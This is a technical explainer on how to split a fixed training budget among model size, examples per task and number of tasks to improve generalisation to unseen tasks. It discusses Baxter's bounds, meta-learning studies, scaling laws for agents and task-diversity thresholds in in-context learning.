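# Dividing a training budget between model size, examples per task and number of tasks, for generalisation to unseen tasks

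## Model size, examples per task and number of tasks as competing uses of a budget

Generalisation to unseen tasks is a machine-learning model's ability to handle a kind of problem that its training data did not contain. Developers can improve it mainly by training a larger model, collecting more examples of each training task, or collecting more distinct tasks. With a fixed budget, spending more on one of these leaves less for the others.

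A team that can afford 100,000 labelled examples (inputs paired with their correct outputs) could collect 1,000 for each of 100 tasks or 10 for each of 10,000 tasks. It also has to choose between a small model and a large one that costs more to train and run.

A task is a problem type with its own rule for what counts as a correct output. Sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable is one task. Deciding whether one sentence contradicts another is a different task, because a different rule decides which answers are right. An unseen task is a task absent from training, and model size is the number of trainable parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. If every task gets the same amount of data, then

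total examples = number of tasks × examples per task.

Both of the team's options satisfy this with a total of 100,000. Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, studied the same choice for meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that the model can learn a new one from few examples. They fixed the total number of labels and asked whether to spend it on a few heavily labelled tasks or many lightly labelled ones, and whether some tasks should get more labels than others. Model size does not appear in the identity. A bigger model raises other costs but not the cost of labelling.

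For agents, meaning models that act through tools or a body, an example is usually a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task. The environment is a third factor. It is the setting the agent acts in, with its own tools, states and rules. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts distinct tasks, distinct environments, and the average number of rollouts for each task–environment pair that has any. If every task ran in every environment, the total number of rollouts would be the product of the three, but it is smaller because most tasks only make sense in some environments.

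Studies count tasks differently. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a study of language models trained on written instructions, treats each dataset as a task. Rewording an instruction does not create a new task, but question answering and question rewriting count as two tasks even when both come from the same source text. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks set in simulated apps, and counts the same instruction with a new starting database as a new task, even if the program that checks the answer stays the same. Under the definition above, the new database is another example of the same task. The same data can therefore be counted as 10,000 tasks in one study and as 1,000 tasks with ten examples each in another.

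### Three degrees of novelty

"Unseen" can also mean several things. Suppose a model has been trained to sort film reviews. A film review that was not in its training data is a new example of a trained task. Scoring hotel reviews from one to five stars is a new task of a trained kind, because the rule is new but training already covered judging opinions. Summarising a court ruling is a new kind of task if nothing in training involved summaries.

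Iyer and colleagues built their evaluation around these three degrees. From 1,991 language tasks in more than 100 categories, they withheld some examples of trained tasks, some whole tasks from trained categories, and some entire categories. Popular datasets appear in several collections, so withheld material could also appear in the training data. To find such overlap, they searched for pairs of training and evaluation tasks in which more than 1% of the evaluation examples shared a run of thirteen tokens (words or pieces of words) with the training data. They inspected the resulting pairs, about 14,000 in total, by hand.

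For agents, the furthest degree is usually a new environment. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) define an environment as an executable set of rules that fix which actions exist, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. More attempts at the same booking in a travel app change neither the goal nor the rules. A request to cancel a booking changes the goal but not the rules. A second travel app, whose tools have different names and effects, changes the rules. In this position paper, they argue that developers who add only attempts and tasks will get agents that break when the rules change. The distinction between attempts, tasks and environments is useful whether or not they are right.

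One study can also test different degrees of generalisation in different domains. In software engineering and in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, He and colleagues tested their agents in worlds absent from training, where a world is something like a code repository or an app with its own contents. For web browsing, they withheld only the tasks. Both kinds of test measure generalisation, but the first is more demanding.

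### Scaling curves and their exponents

Researchers usually describe the return on one of these purchases with a power law:

loss = constant × quantity^(−exponent) + floor.

Loss measures error, so lower is better. The floor is the error that remains however large the quantity becomes. The exponent sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks as the quantity grows.

In an invented example, the quantity is the number of tasks, the constant is 3 and the exponent is 0.25. The reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, is then 0.95 with 100 tasks and 0.30 with 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in tasks cuts it to about a third. With an exponent of 0.5, the same increase would cut it to a tenth. Halving the reducible loss takes sixteen times as many tasks at an exponent of 0.25, and four times as many at 0.5.

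When two quantities matter, researchers commonly give each its own term and add the terms. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, write a language model's loss this way, with one term for parameters, one for training tokens, and a constant floor. For agents, He and colleagues apply the same form to tasks, environments and rollouts. Agents that either succeed or fail have no smooth loss, so He and colleagues use minus the logarithm of the success rate, which falls as success rises. They also add an interaction term, since the value of extra tasks may depend on how many environments there are to run them in.

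### One-axis sweeps and matched-budget comparisons

A one-axis sweep varies one quantity and holds the others fixed. It is the natural way to measure an exponent, and it cannot by itself tell the team what to buy. Suppose the true law, again invented, is

loss = 0.5 + 3 × tasks^(−0.25) + 3 × (examples per task)^(−0.5).

A sweep that varies only the number of tasks or only the examples per task also changes the total number of examples, so it favours whichever quantity it varies. With examples per task held at 100, raising the number of tasks from 100 to 10,000 lowers loss from 1.75 to 1.10, but it also raises the total from 10,000 examples to a million, and the team has 100,000. With the number of tasks held at 1,000, raising examples per task from 10 to 1,000 lowers loss from 1.98 to 1.13, over the same growth in the total.

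A matched-budget comparison fixes the total and changes only the division:

| Tasks | Examples per task | Loss from too few tasks | Loss from too few examples | Total loss, with floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.75 |

Under this law, the middle option does better than both of the team's original options. The split with the most examples per task is not the best, even though examples per task has the larger exponent, because by that point adding more examples brings little further improvement.

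Sweeps can still help with allocation. Someone who has swept every quantity can combine the fitted curves into one formula and calculate the best split, but the result is a prediction that depends on the formula being right about combinations that no sweep included. A set of sweeps can also contain matched comparisons. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) describes two designs from the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on compute-optimal training (the best division of computing power between parameters and tokens). One design fixed the model's size and varied the tokens, while the other fixed the compute and varied both. If the first design is repeated at several sizes, some of the runs will use the same amount of compute and can be compared afterwards.

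Recent work on agents uses matched designs. Szot and colleagues hold the total number of tasks constant and compare many apps with few tasks each against few apps with many tasks each. Every task in their training data has exactly one demonstration, so the comparison does not test the effect of examples per task. He and colleagues first compare two training runs of the same model that use equal numbers of tokens and equal compute but divide the data differently. In their sweeps over tasks and over environments, one count rises while the number of task–environment pairs, the rollouts per pair and the number of training updates stay constant, so the extra tasks or environments do not add data. The first thing to check before using a sweep's exponent to divide a budget is whether the total amount of data grew during the sweep.

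### Which budget binds

The example so far assumes that labels are the scarce resource, which is often true when experts have to write or check every answer. In other projects the limit may be compute, the cost of building tasks, or the cost of running the finished model. Each limit changes how much of the budget it takes to increase model size, examples per task or number of tasks.

Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) breaks the 6 down into about 2 operations per parameter to send one token forward through the network and about 4 for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. (The rule leaves out further operations that grow with the length of the text.) If the team's 100,000 examples run to 500 tokens each, one pass over them takes about 3 × 10^17 operations for a model of one billion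 parameters and ten times that for a model of ten billion. The formula doesn't include the number of tasks, so 100 tasks of 1,000 examples take the same compute as 10,000 tasks of 10, as long as the examples are equally long. A compute limit therefore forces a trade-off between model size and the amount of data, but doesn't determine how to divide the data among tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate its own rollouts, which takes another 2 operations per parameter for each token.

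Building costs depend almost entirely on the number of tasks and environments. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use reinforcement learning environments. Several said one task, meaning an instruction plus a grader that scores the result, costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. At $1,000 a task, 100 tasks cost $100,000 and 10,000 tasks cost $10 million, a difference that the identity for total examples leaves out.

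An environment's cost per task also depends on how many tasks share it. A $300,000 replica adds $1,000 to the price of each task if it hosts 300 tasks, and $10,000 if it hosts 30. Barber and Denain report that an imitation spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while coding environments more often hold just one, because setting up a repository is fairly cheap. They compare these prices with an estimate by the company Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. By that estimate, a typical task costs less to build than to train on, and a cheap, badly graded task can waste more money on compute than it saved in building costs.

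The compute needed to run the finished model depends on its size and on how much people use it. Each token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a model that serves three times as many tokens as it trained on uses as much compute in service as in training. Developers who expect heavy use therefore train a small model for longer than they would if they considered only training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of LLaMA-3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, where the compute-optimal ratio is about 20. Roberts and colleagues add that a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. These considerations do not determine the number of tasks. A tight limit on running compute restricts the model's size first, and the developer divides the remaining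 training budget between tasks and examples.

### An exchange rate between diversity and sample size

In a forum comment about missing scaling laws, the writer Gwern Branwen asked about the "exchange rate between diversity of problems and sample size of problems", meaning how much extra data per problem makes up for having fewer kinds of problem. Branwen guessed that learning a single problem from scratch can take an absurd amount of data, that a model trained on the same amount spread over millions of problems could learn a new one quickly, and that the best split lies between these extremes.

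Such a rate can vary with the number of tasks and the number of examples per task. Under the invented law above, a team with 100 tasks of 1,000 examples each that drops 1% of its tasks needs about 5% more examples per task to reach the same loss. A team with 10,000 tasks of 10 examples each that drops 1% of its tasks needs only about 0.16% more.

That calculation treats every task as equally different from the rest, but Branwen saw that defining the difference was the hard part. Nobody could explain in what sense a batch of assorted language datasets is more diverse than additional random web pages. Ten thousand tasks might be slight variations on one. Existing studies use workable rules in place of a definition. A study by He and colleagues counts two task descriptions as distinct only if their numerical representations lie more than a set distance apart, and repeats the analysis under five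 other rules. Zhang and colleagues propose that two environments differ only if some way of acting would give the agent different observations or feedback in each. Such rules can remove duplicates but are less useful for measuring how much variety a collection has.

To get round the problem, Branwen suggested starting with artificial data, where the experimenter controls the variety. The experimenter would generate a set of short random programs and train models on the sequences they print, varying both the number of programs and the number of sequences. Each model would then be trained further on real data, such as source code, to work out how many extra sequences make up for having one fewer program. For real datasets, Branwen tentatively suggested that a collection might count as more diverse if fitting its different portions takes more separate parts of a network.

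## Dividing a fixed number of labelled examples among tasks

A model can do badly on a new task because it trained on too few tasks or on too few examples of each. Suppose the team with 100,000 labels wants a model that can learn to recognise any handwritten character, where each task is to tell one character from all the others. If the team labels only a few characters, the model may learn features that work only for those characters. If it labels thousands of characters with two or three images each, the model trains on the full range of tasks but has little evidence about which features distinguish the characters and which are incidental to those images. More images of the same few characters cannot make up for the missing characters. It is less clear whether more characters can make up for having few images of each, which is why two published rules for dividing a labelling budget disagree.

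### Baxter's bounds

Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, calculated how much data is enough for a model with two parts. A representation turns each input into a set of features, and all tasks share it. Each task then has a small part of its own that turns the features into an answer. In a neural network, the early layers can serve as the representation, with a separate output layer for each task. Baxter assumed that training tasks and future tasks are random draws from the same distribution, such as all the characters in all the world's scripts. (Baxter's word for this distribution is "environment", which here has nothing to do with the apps and code repositories that agents act in.)

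Examples from one task are not enough to determine what the representation should be. A network could recognise the handwritten digit 1 perfectly with a single feature, whether the image is a 1. That feature is useless for recognising any other character, and more images of 1s would not reveal this problem.

Let a be the number of examples it takes to learn a task's own part with the right representation already in place, and b the extra number it takes to learn the representation as well. A task learned alone takes a + b examples. When n tasks share a representation, they split the cost of learning it:

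examples per task ≈ a + b/n.

In a neural network, *a* grows with the number of parameters specific to each task, and *b* grows with the number of parameters in the representation. Baxter argued that *b* is much larger than *a* in fields such as speech and character recognition, where people know little in advance about which features will work.

This formula covers new examples of the n trained tasks. A representation that transfers to unseen tasks also needs enough tasks to learn from, and Baxter's bound for that is about b tasks. At n = b each task needs about a examples, so

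total examples ≈ a × b,

and every new task afterwards takes only about a.

If a = 100 and b = 10,000, and we ignore the constants that the bounds leave out, one task learned alone takes 10,100 examples. A hundred tasks that share a representation take 200 each, or 20,000 in total, while training them separately would take about a million. Transfer to unseen tasks requires 10,000 training tasks with about 100 examples each, or 1,000,000 examples in total. Each new task then needs 100 examples instead of 10,100, so the savings match the initial 1,000,000 examples after about 100 new tasks. If the team also has a use for the 10,000 training tasks, sharing saves examples before any new task is added, because learning the training tasks separately would take 101 million examples.

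With these numbers, neither of the team's options meets both conditions. Labelling 1,000 examples for each of 100 tasks provides five times as many examples as each trained task needs, but only a hundredth of the tasks the transfer bound requires. Labelling 10 examples for each of 10,000 tasks provides enough tasks, but only a tenth of the examples each one needs.

The team may still do well with fewer examples or tasks, because the bounds are sufficient conditions for the worst possible family of tasks. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) proved that the number of examples per task cannot be much lower in general, at least for networks whose units switch on or off. He could not prove the same for the number of tasks, and experiments suggest that this second bound is very loose. It grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the shared features, yet in one experiment,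 features with several hundred thousand parameters, learned from 400 Japanese characters, were good enough to classify some 2,600 others. If 400 tasks were also enough in the worked case, the team would need 125 examples of each, or 50,000 in total, and the examples saved by sharing would make up for these after five new tasks.

An experiment in Baxter's 1995 paper suggests why so few tasks can be enough. The inputs were strips of ten pixels with a run of one to four lit pixels, and the 14 tasks were yes/no rules that depended only on the length of the run. The examples needed per task fell as the number of tasks rose, as the bound predicts, but features learned from a single task already worked well for the rest. To solve any one rule, the network had to learn to ignore the run's position, which was half of what the other rules required.

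In Baxter's general bounds, halving the tolerated gap between measured and true error roughly quadruples both the number of tasks and the number of examples per task, so the total number of examples rises about sixteenfold.

Learning tasks together does not always reduce the number of examples needed. Baxter (1998), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, points out that if the tasks have no small set of features in common, the model will learn poor features. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, found an exact limit for a simple kind of model whose shared features are weighted sums of the inputs. If there are no more tasks than shared features, learning the tasks together takes as many examples as learning them separately. With more tasks, the number of examples needed per task starts to fall as Baxter's formula describes.

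### Task diversity as an explicit condition

Random draws from a distribution will eventually be varied. A real collection of tasks may not be, and Baxter's formulas contain nothing that measures the difference. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, added such a quantity, written ν. With m examples of each of n training tasks and r examples of the new task, their bound on the avoidable error is roughly

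(1/ν) × √((a + b/n) / m) + √(a / r).

Here a and b again stand for the complexity of a task's own part and of the representation, though the paper measures complexity slightly differently. The term with r is the error from learning the new task's own part. The rest is the error in the representation, and it contains Baxter's a + b/n. Dividing by ν makes that error larger when the training tasks cover the features poorly. If every character in the training data consists of straight strokes, ν is close to zero for a family that includes characters with curved strokes, and adding more images will not bring the bound down.

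Earlier theory had found less benefit from extra examples. In 2016, Maurer and colleagues derived a bound whose main term shrinks only as the number of training tasks grows, which would mean that more examples of those tasks cannot improve performance on new ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues thought this matched practice poorly, since most applications of transfer learning train on a few tasks with a lot of data. They credit their own earlier work and Du and colleagues (2020) with overcoming this limit for models whose task-specific parts are linear. Both papers assumed diverse tasks and the same distribution of inputs in every task, and Tripuraneni and colleagues extended the argument to general models. The assumption about inputs is strong. It fits a set of photographs that different users label by different rules, but not a mixture of film reviews and court rulings.

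If the total number of examples is fixed at N, then m = N/n, and the expression under the first root in their bound becomes (an + b)/N, which grows with the number of tasks. At a = 100, b = 10,000 and N = 100,000, the representation error is 0.45/ν for 100 tasks and 3.2/ν for 10,000 tasks. The formula omits constants, so only the ratio means much, but ν would have to be about seven times higher for the 10,000 tasks to be the better choice. Under this bound, the only reason to add tasks is to cover more of the features that new tasks will need.

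*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies a similar definition of diversity to in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. With only a few training tasks and unlimited examples of each, the error on the trained tasks goes to zero, but the model may improve little on new ones. In the paper's experiments, however, transfer worked with a fairly small number of tasks, and it worked better when the new task was close to the trained ones. Other experiments on in-context learning have found thresholds in the number of tasks, which the next section discusses.

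### Learning from tasks too small to solve

Sometimes only a few labelled examples are available for each task, as when many users each tag a handful of photographs. Kong and colleagues asked in 2020 whether many tasks with little data can make up for a shortage of tasks with a lot of data. They studied this for linear regression and did not look for the best way to divide a fixed budget.

Aliakbarpour and colleagues found the minimum number of examples per task needed to learn a shared representation for yes/no classification tasks. The representation reduces each input to k features, each a weighted sum of the original measurements, and each task has its own classifier, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary in the space of features. The minimum is k + 2 examples per task. With k + 1, the representation cannot be learned, however many tasks there are.

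The case of one feature shows why. The representation places every example on a line, and a task's classifier cuts the line at one point. A single cut can classify any two examples correctly, whatever their labels, so two examples per task give no information about whether the representation is right. With three examples, a positive one may lie between two negative ones, in which case no cut will work and the representation must be wrong. The learner therefore looks for the representation under which the fewest tasks contain examples that no boundary can classify correctly.

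Surprisingly, the model can learn what the training tasks have in common from k + 2 examples of each, even though that is far too few to learn any one of them. It still needs many more examples of a new task to learn that task's boundary. The result assumes that some representation fits every task perfectly, so it does not cover mislabelled data, where a single wrong label could make a good representation look bad.

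With so few examples per task, the number of tasks in the bound is very large and grows exponentially with k. For five features and a tolerated error of 10%, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds allow either about 500 examples per task or 7 examples per task with a thousand times as many tasks. The second option uses about 14 times as many labels in total, although both figures are upper bounds, so the true difference may be smaller. A team that pays per label would not choose the second option based on these bounds, but a company with millions of users who are each willing to label only seven photographs might have no other choice.

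### A constant number of examples per task

The bounds so far give a sufficient amount of data, but not the best way to divide a fixed amount. Cioba and colleagues studied this division for MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. MAML learns initial parameters from which a model can adapt to a new task in one or a few training steps. For each training task, it starts from the shared initial parameters, takes these steps on some of the task's examples, and measures the adapted model's error on the rest. It then adjusts the initial parameters to reduce the average error across many tasks.

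Standard image benchmarks for such methods generate new tasks throughout training by recombining a pool of labelled images, so the number of tasks is unlimited. Cioba and colleagues instead fixed the set of tasks before training and held the total number of labels constant. They used half of each training task's data to adapt the model and half to measure its error.

They first solved the problem mathematically for linear regression. Each task is to predict a number as a weighted sum of p inputs, and the weights vary from task to task around a common average. When the tasks are equally hard and the budget is large, the expected loss has the form

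loss ≈ floor + G(m)/n,

where n is again the number of tasks, m the number of examples per task, and G(m) stands for the noise that one task of that size contributes to the shared starting point. Because the starting point is an average over tasks, the noise shrinks as tasks accumulate. Substituting n = N/m gives a loss of floor + m × G(m)/N. The budget N scales the last term up or down without moving its minimum, so the best number of examples per task is the same at every large budget. It is proportional to p. A team whose budget doubles should spend the whole increase on new tasks.

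Noisier labels raise the best number of examples per task, but not by much. In Cioba and colleagues' approximation for small training steps, that number is about 26% higher when label noise varies as much as the differences between tasks than when labels are perfect.

They then tested the prediction on two image datasets, CIFAR-FS and mini-ImageNet, with a small convolutional network. Each task was to tell apart five randomly chosen classes of image, and tasks could share classes. The best number settled at about 7 images per class on CIFAR-FS and about 10 on mini-ImageNet, or about 35 and 50 labels per task. The team's 100,000 labels would be enough for roughly 2,900 tasks at the CIFAR-FS figure and 2,000 at the mini-ImageNet one.

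The optimum was constant only at large budgets. At small budgets it was about 20 images per class on CIFAR-FS and about 5 on mini-ImageNet, so a small trial would have overestimated the large-budget optimum on CIFAR-FS and underestimated it on mini-ImageNet. The accuracy curves also flattened as the budget grew, which makes the exact choice matter less. The linear regression formula, which multiplies the number of parameters by a constant, does not carry over to images, because the CIFAR-FS network has more than 100,000 parameters and its optimum was 35 labels per task. The image experiments support the claim that the optimum is constant at large budgets, but only on two datasets and for one learning method.

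### Easy and hard tasks

All of this assumes tasks are equally difficult. Cioba and colleagues made some of the CIFAR-FS tasks harder in two ways. In one version, each image's label had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random other class. In the other, all five classes of a task came from the same broad group (animals, plants, or objects and scenes), so they were harder to tell apart.

The best number of images per class was higher when training and testing on hard tasks alone than on easy tasks alone, which at a fixed budget means using fewer tasks. The paper's linear theory predicts the same when tasks are hard because their labels are noisy. It predicts the opposite when tasks are hard because their inputs cover a narrow range, since a narrower range also weakens the effect of each training step and so lowers the optimum. That harder tasks need more examples each is therefore more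 a finding about these image tasks than a general law.

The advice reversed when the training set mixed easy and hard tasks. Cioba and colleagues took 333 of each, kept the total at about 50,000 labels, and varied only how many went to each kind. The test set contained equal numbers of both. Accuracy was slightly higher when the easy tasks got more of the data. Their explanation is that what a model learns from easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and that easy tasks take fewer examples to learn from. That seems plausible for the noisy labels in particular, since a fifth of the extra labels on a hard task would be random. But because the experiment tested both kinds equally, it doesn't show how to divide the labels when a developer's users care only about the hard tasks.

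### A constant ratio of classes to images

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a different rule for ordinary image classifiers in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*. They trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying the number of classes from 2 to 1,000 and the total number of images from 1,000 to 100,000. They then froze each network's features, trained a new final layer on each of six other image datasets, and measured the error on that dataset.

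They count classes, whereas Cioba and colleagues counted five-way tasks, but the two units are similar. Baxter argued that recognising many faces is better described as a collection of tasks, one for each face, than as one large task, and ImageNet's classes can be treated in the same way.

At a fixed total, the best result came from a middling number of classes. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a bound on the error in the new dataset. With n classes and m images per class, the part that depends on the split is

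A/√m + B/√n,

where A and B depend on the data and not on the size of the dataset. The term with B reflects how far a random set of n classes falls short of representing all the classes it came from, so it plays much the same part as ν does in the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues. For a fixed total N = n × m, the sum is smallest when

n/m = (B/A)².

The best ratio of classes to images per class is therefore the same for every N, and both numbers grow as the square root of N. With four times as many labels, the best split has twice as many classes and twice as many images in each.

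This means the best split can be estimated with little computation. Zhang and colleagues trained on 5,000 images divided among 10, 50 and 200 classes, fitted the curve to the three results, and used the ratio to choose the number of classes for larger datasets. To learn features for classifying CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they chose 190 classes for 50,000 images and 269 for 100,000. Compared with using all 1,000 ImageNet classes, their method lowered the average error over the six datasets from 54.3% to 50.9% at 50,000 images, and from 48.4% to 46.6% at 100,000. The method did about as well as an exhaustive search at the full dataset size. Quite different numbers of classes often gave similar errors, so the minimum is again shallow.

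Zhang and colleagues' results also allow a rough test of the square-root rule. Under that rule, doubling the data should multiply the best number of classes by about 1.4. If the best number of images per class were constant, the factor would be 2. They fitted the curve separately at 50,000 and 100,000 images for each of the six datasets, and the best number of classes rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.6. All six factors are closer to 1.4 than to 2, although shallow minima make the estimates noisy and the fits assume the form of the curve.

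### Why the two rules differ

The table applies each rule to three budgets. It uses the CIFAR-FS optimum of 35 labels per task for MAML, and the ratio Zhang and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10. The last row goes beyond the sizes they tested.

| Total labels | Five-way tasks for MAML, 35 labels each | ImageNet classes | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,430 | 190 | 263 |
| 100,000 | 2,860 | 269 | 372 |
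| 200,000 | 5,710 | 380 | 526 |

The rules differ because they rest on different assumptions about the error that comes from having few examples per task. In the linear model of MAML, that error is noise in an average, and enough tasks will remove it. Once each task has a workable number of examples, it is therefore always better to add tasks than to add examples per task. In the bound for image classifiers, the error from having few images per class is a separate term, A/√m, which extra classes do not reduce. Both terms have to shrink together as the budget grows, so the number of classes and the number of images per class must both grow. They grow at the same rate only because both terms contain a square root. With unequal exponents, as in the invented law of the previous section, one would grow faster than the other.

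Which assumption is right depends partly on how the model learns. *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning* (Al-Shedivat, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares MAML with Reptile, a similar method that also learns a starting point but does not hold back any of a task's examples to check the adapted model. The paper's bound on the gap between training and test error for MAML shrinks towards zero as tasks are added. The bound for Reptile has an extra term proportional to 1/m that remains however many tasks are added, because a model scored on the examples it has just adapted to can look better than it is.

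One experiment divided 300,000 labels into tasks with one, three or five images per class for adaptation. MAML did better with more tasks and fewer labels in each, while Reptile did better with fewer, larger tasks. Both methods had the same data and budget, so the best split depends on the learning method as well as on the tasks.

These results do not fit well with those of Cioba and colleagues, who also used MAML on mini-ImageNet and found that accuracy rose up to about ten images per class. Al-Shedivat and colleagues found the opposite trend over a range almost entirely below ten. To measure the error, Cioba and colleagues held back half of each task's images, while Al-Shedivat and colleagues held back one per class whatever the size of the task. This difference may explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown that it does. Until then, the figure of 50 labels per task is best read as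 the result of one procedure.

The trade-off also depends on what an extra task or class adds to the data. In the MAML experiments, a new task recombines classes from a fixed pool, so adding tasks does not necessarily add new kinds of image. A new ImageNet class does add a new kind of image, but when the total number of images is fixed, it leaves fewer for the other classes. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the same images and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into more and more groups, which served as classes. The trade-off disappeared, and error tended to fall as the number of groups rose. A team that can get more tasks by relabelling its existing data at little expense does not face the choice that either rule describes.

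A team that does face it can run two pilots, one with four times as many labels as the other, and find the best split in each. If the best number of examples per task is about the same in both, the constant rule is the better guide for scaling up; if it is roughly twice as high in the larger pilot, the square-root rule is better. A very small pilot could give a misleading result, because the optimum on CIFAR-FS fell from 20 images per class to 7 before it settled. Accuracy changes little near the best split, so each pilot must repeat its runs several times to locate it, but a moderate error in the split will reduce accuracy only slightly.

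## How many tasks it takes before a model stops memorising them

The rules for dividing labels assume that training on many tasks teaches a model something it can reuse on new ones. But a model trained on a finite list of tasks can instead memorise a rule for each task, work out which task it currently faces, and apply the matching rule. This works better on the trained tasks than any general method, but it fails on tasks outside the list. In small models, the number of training tasks largely determines whether the model memorises tasks or learns a general method. It also determines whether more examples per task make the model better or worse at unseen tasks.

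### Recognising a task or working it out

The clearest evidence comes from in-context learning of linear regression, because both ideal predictors have exact formulas there. Each task is again a weighted sum of d input numbers, with d hidden coefficients as the weights and some noise in the label. A prompt contains several labelled inputs from one task, followed by an unlabelled input whose label the model has to predict. Each prompt counts as one example of its task, and the labelled pairs inside it are called in-context examples.

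The experimenter draws the list of tasks once, before training. Each training prompt uses a random task from the list with fresh inputs and noise, so no prompt repeats even when its task does.

The memorising predictor uses the list. It checks how well each listed task fits the labelled pairs in the prompt and gives the task a weight of

exp(−sum of squared errors / (2 × noise variance)).

It then averages the listed tasks with these weights. A task that fits badly gets almost no weight, so after a few pairs the average is usually close to a single listed task.

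The general predictor is ridge regression, which needs no list:

coefficients = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here X holds the prompt's labelled inputs, one per row, y holds their labels, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The formula finds coefficients that fit the input-label pairs and pulls them towards zero, more strongly when the pairs are few or noisy. No predictor does better on new tasks whose true coefficients are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

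Suppose tasks have one coefficient, the list contains only 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25. A prompt comes from an unlisted task with coefficient 2.5, and every pair in it has an input of 1 and a label of 2.5. The memorising predictor estimates 2.96 after one pair and 3.00 after sixteen, so its error grows with more pairs. Ridge regression estimates 2.00 after one pair and 2.46 after sixteen. If the true coefficient and the labels were 3 instead, the memorising predictor would be almost exactly right after one pair, while ridge regression would estimate 2.40.

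Training rewards accuracy only on the tasks in the training set, so a model with the lowest possible training loss would always memorise them. A model that solves unseen tasks therefore has a training loss above that minimum.

### The threshold in linear regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on lists of regression tasks, varying the number of tasks in the list. Each task had 8 coefficients, each prompt held up to 16 in-context examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. The base model had 8 layers and a width of 128, so it represented each item in the prompt with 128 numbers. It trained on 128 million prompts regardless of the list's length, so the main experiment compares lists at the same training budget.

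With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor, as accurate as possible on trained tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its error on new ones fell towards that of ridge regression. The memorising predictor also improved, since a larger set of training tasks is more likely to include one close to the new task, but it did so much more slowly. On tasks halfway between two trained ones, the transformer did no better than the memorising predictor with 32 training tasks, did better but fell short of ridge regression with 1,024, and matched ridge regression with 32,768.

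Raventós and colleagues then kept each list of tasks fixed and raised the number of prompts per task by doubling and quadrupling the number in each training step. For lists of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra prompts encouraged memorising, and the model's predictions moved away from ridge regression. For lists of 32,768 tasks or more, the extra prompts moved its predictions closer to ridge regression, on new tasks as well as trained ones. Raventós and colleagues call the point where the effect reverses, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the task-diversity threshold. They found the same threshold when they doubled the number of training steps instead.

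At 16,384 tasks, the base model saw about 7,800 prompts per task, and more prompts per task would have made it worse at unseen tasks. At 32,768 tasks, it saw about 3,900 per task, and more would have helped. A power law with a separate term for examples per task cannot describe both cases, because its loss always falls as examples are added. Anyone who fits such a law to data from one side of the threshold will wrongly predict whether adding examples helps or hurts on the other side. A developer can check which side a model is on by training two versions on the same tasks, one with more examples per task, and testing both on tasks withheld from training. If the version with more examples does worse, the budget is better spent on more tasks.

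### What raises and lowers the threshold

In one experiment, the threshold grew in proportion to the number of coefficients. Raventós and colleagues raised that number from 8 to 16 and then 32, lengthened the prompts in proportion, and kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The threshold rose from roughly 2^14 to 2^15 and then 2^16 tasks, whereas the number of tasks needed to place a trained task near every possible new one would grow exponentially. Three sizes are limited evidence of a trend, and other families may behave differently, particularly those whose tasks combine a small set of reusable parts.

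Raventós and colleagues increased the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, over three orders of magnitude. As they did, the number of tasks needed before the model stopped memorising them fell consistently. Weight decay also made the model less accurate, so it is a poor substitute for more tasks.

Larger models needed more tasks. A small transformer with 4 layers and a width of 64 had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, about an eighth of the base model's. Adding layers to the small model or widening it raised its threshold, but widening the base model had no effect. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the small model's capacity limits how much it can memorise, whereas the base model is already large enough for capacity not to matter. Capacity need not mean parameter count, since Kirsch and colleagues found in a classification task that the memory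 a model can use while reading its prompt mattered more. A developer who trains a larger model on fewer tasks to stay within budget could therefore fall below the threshold, because a larger model can need more tasks.

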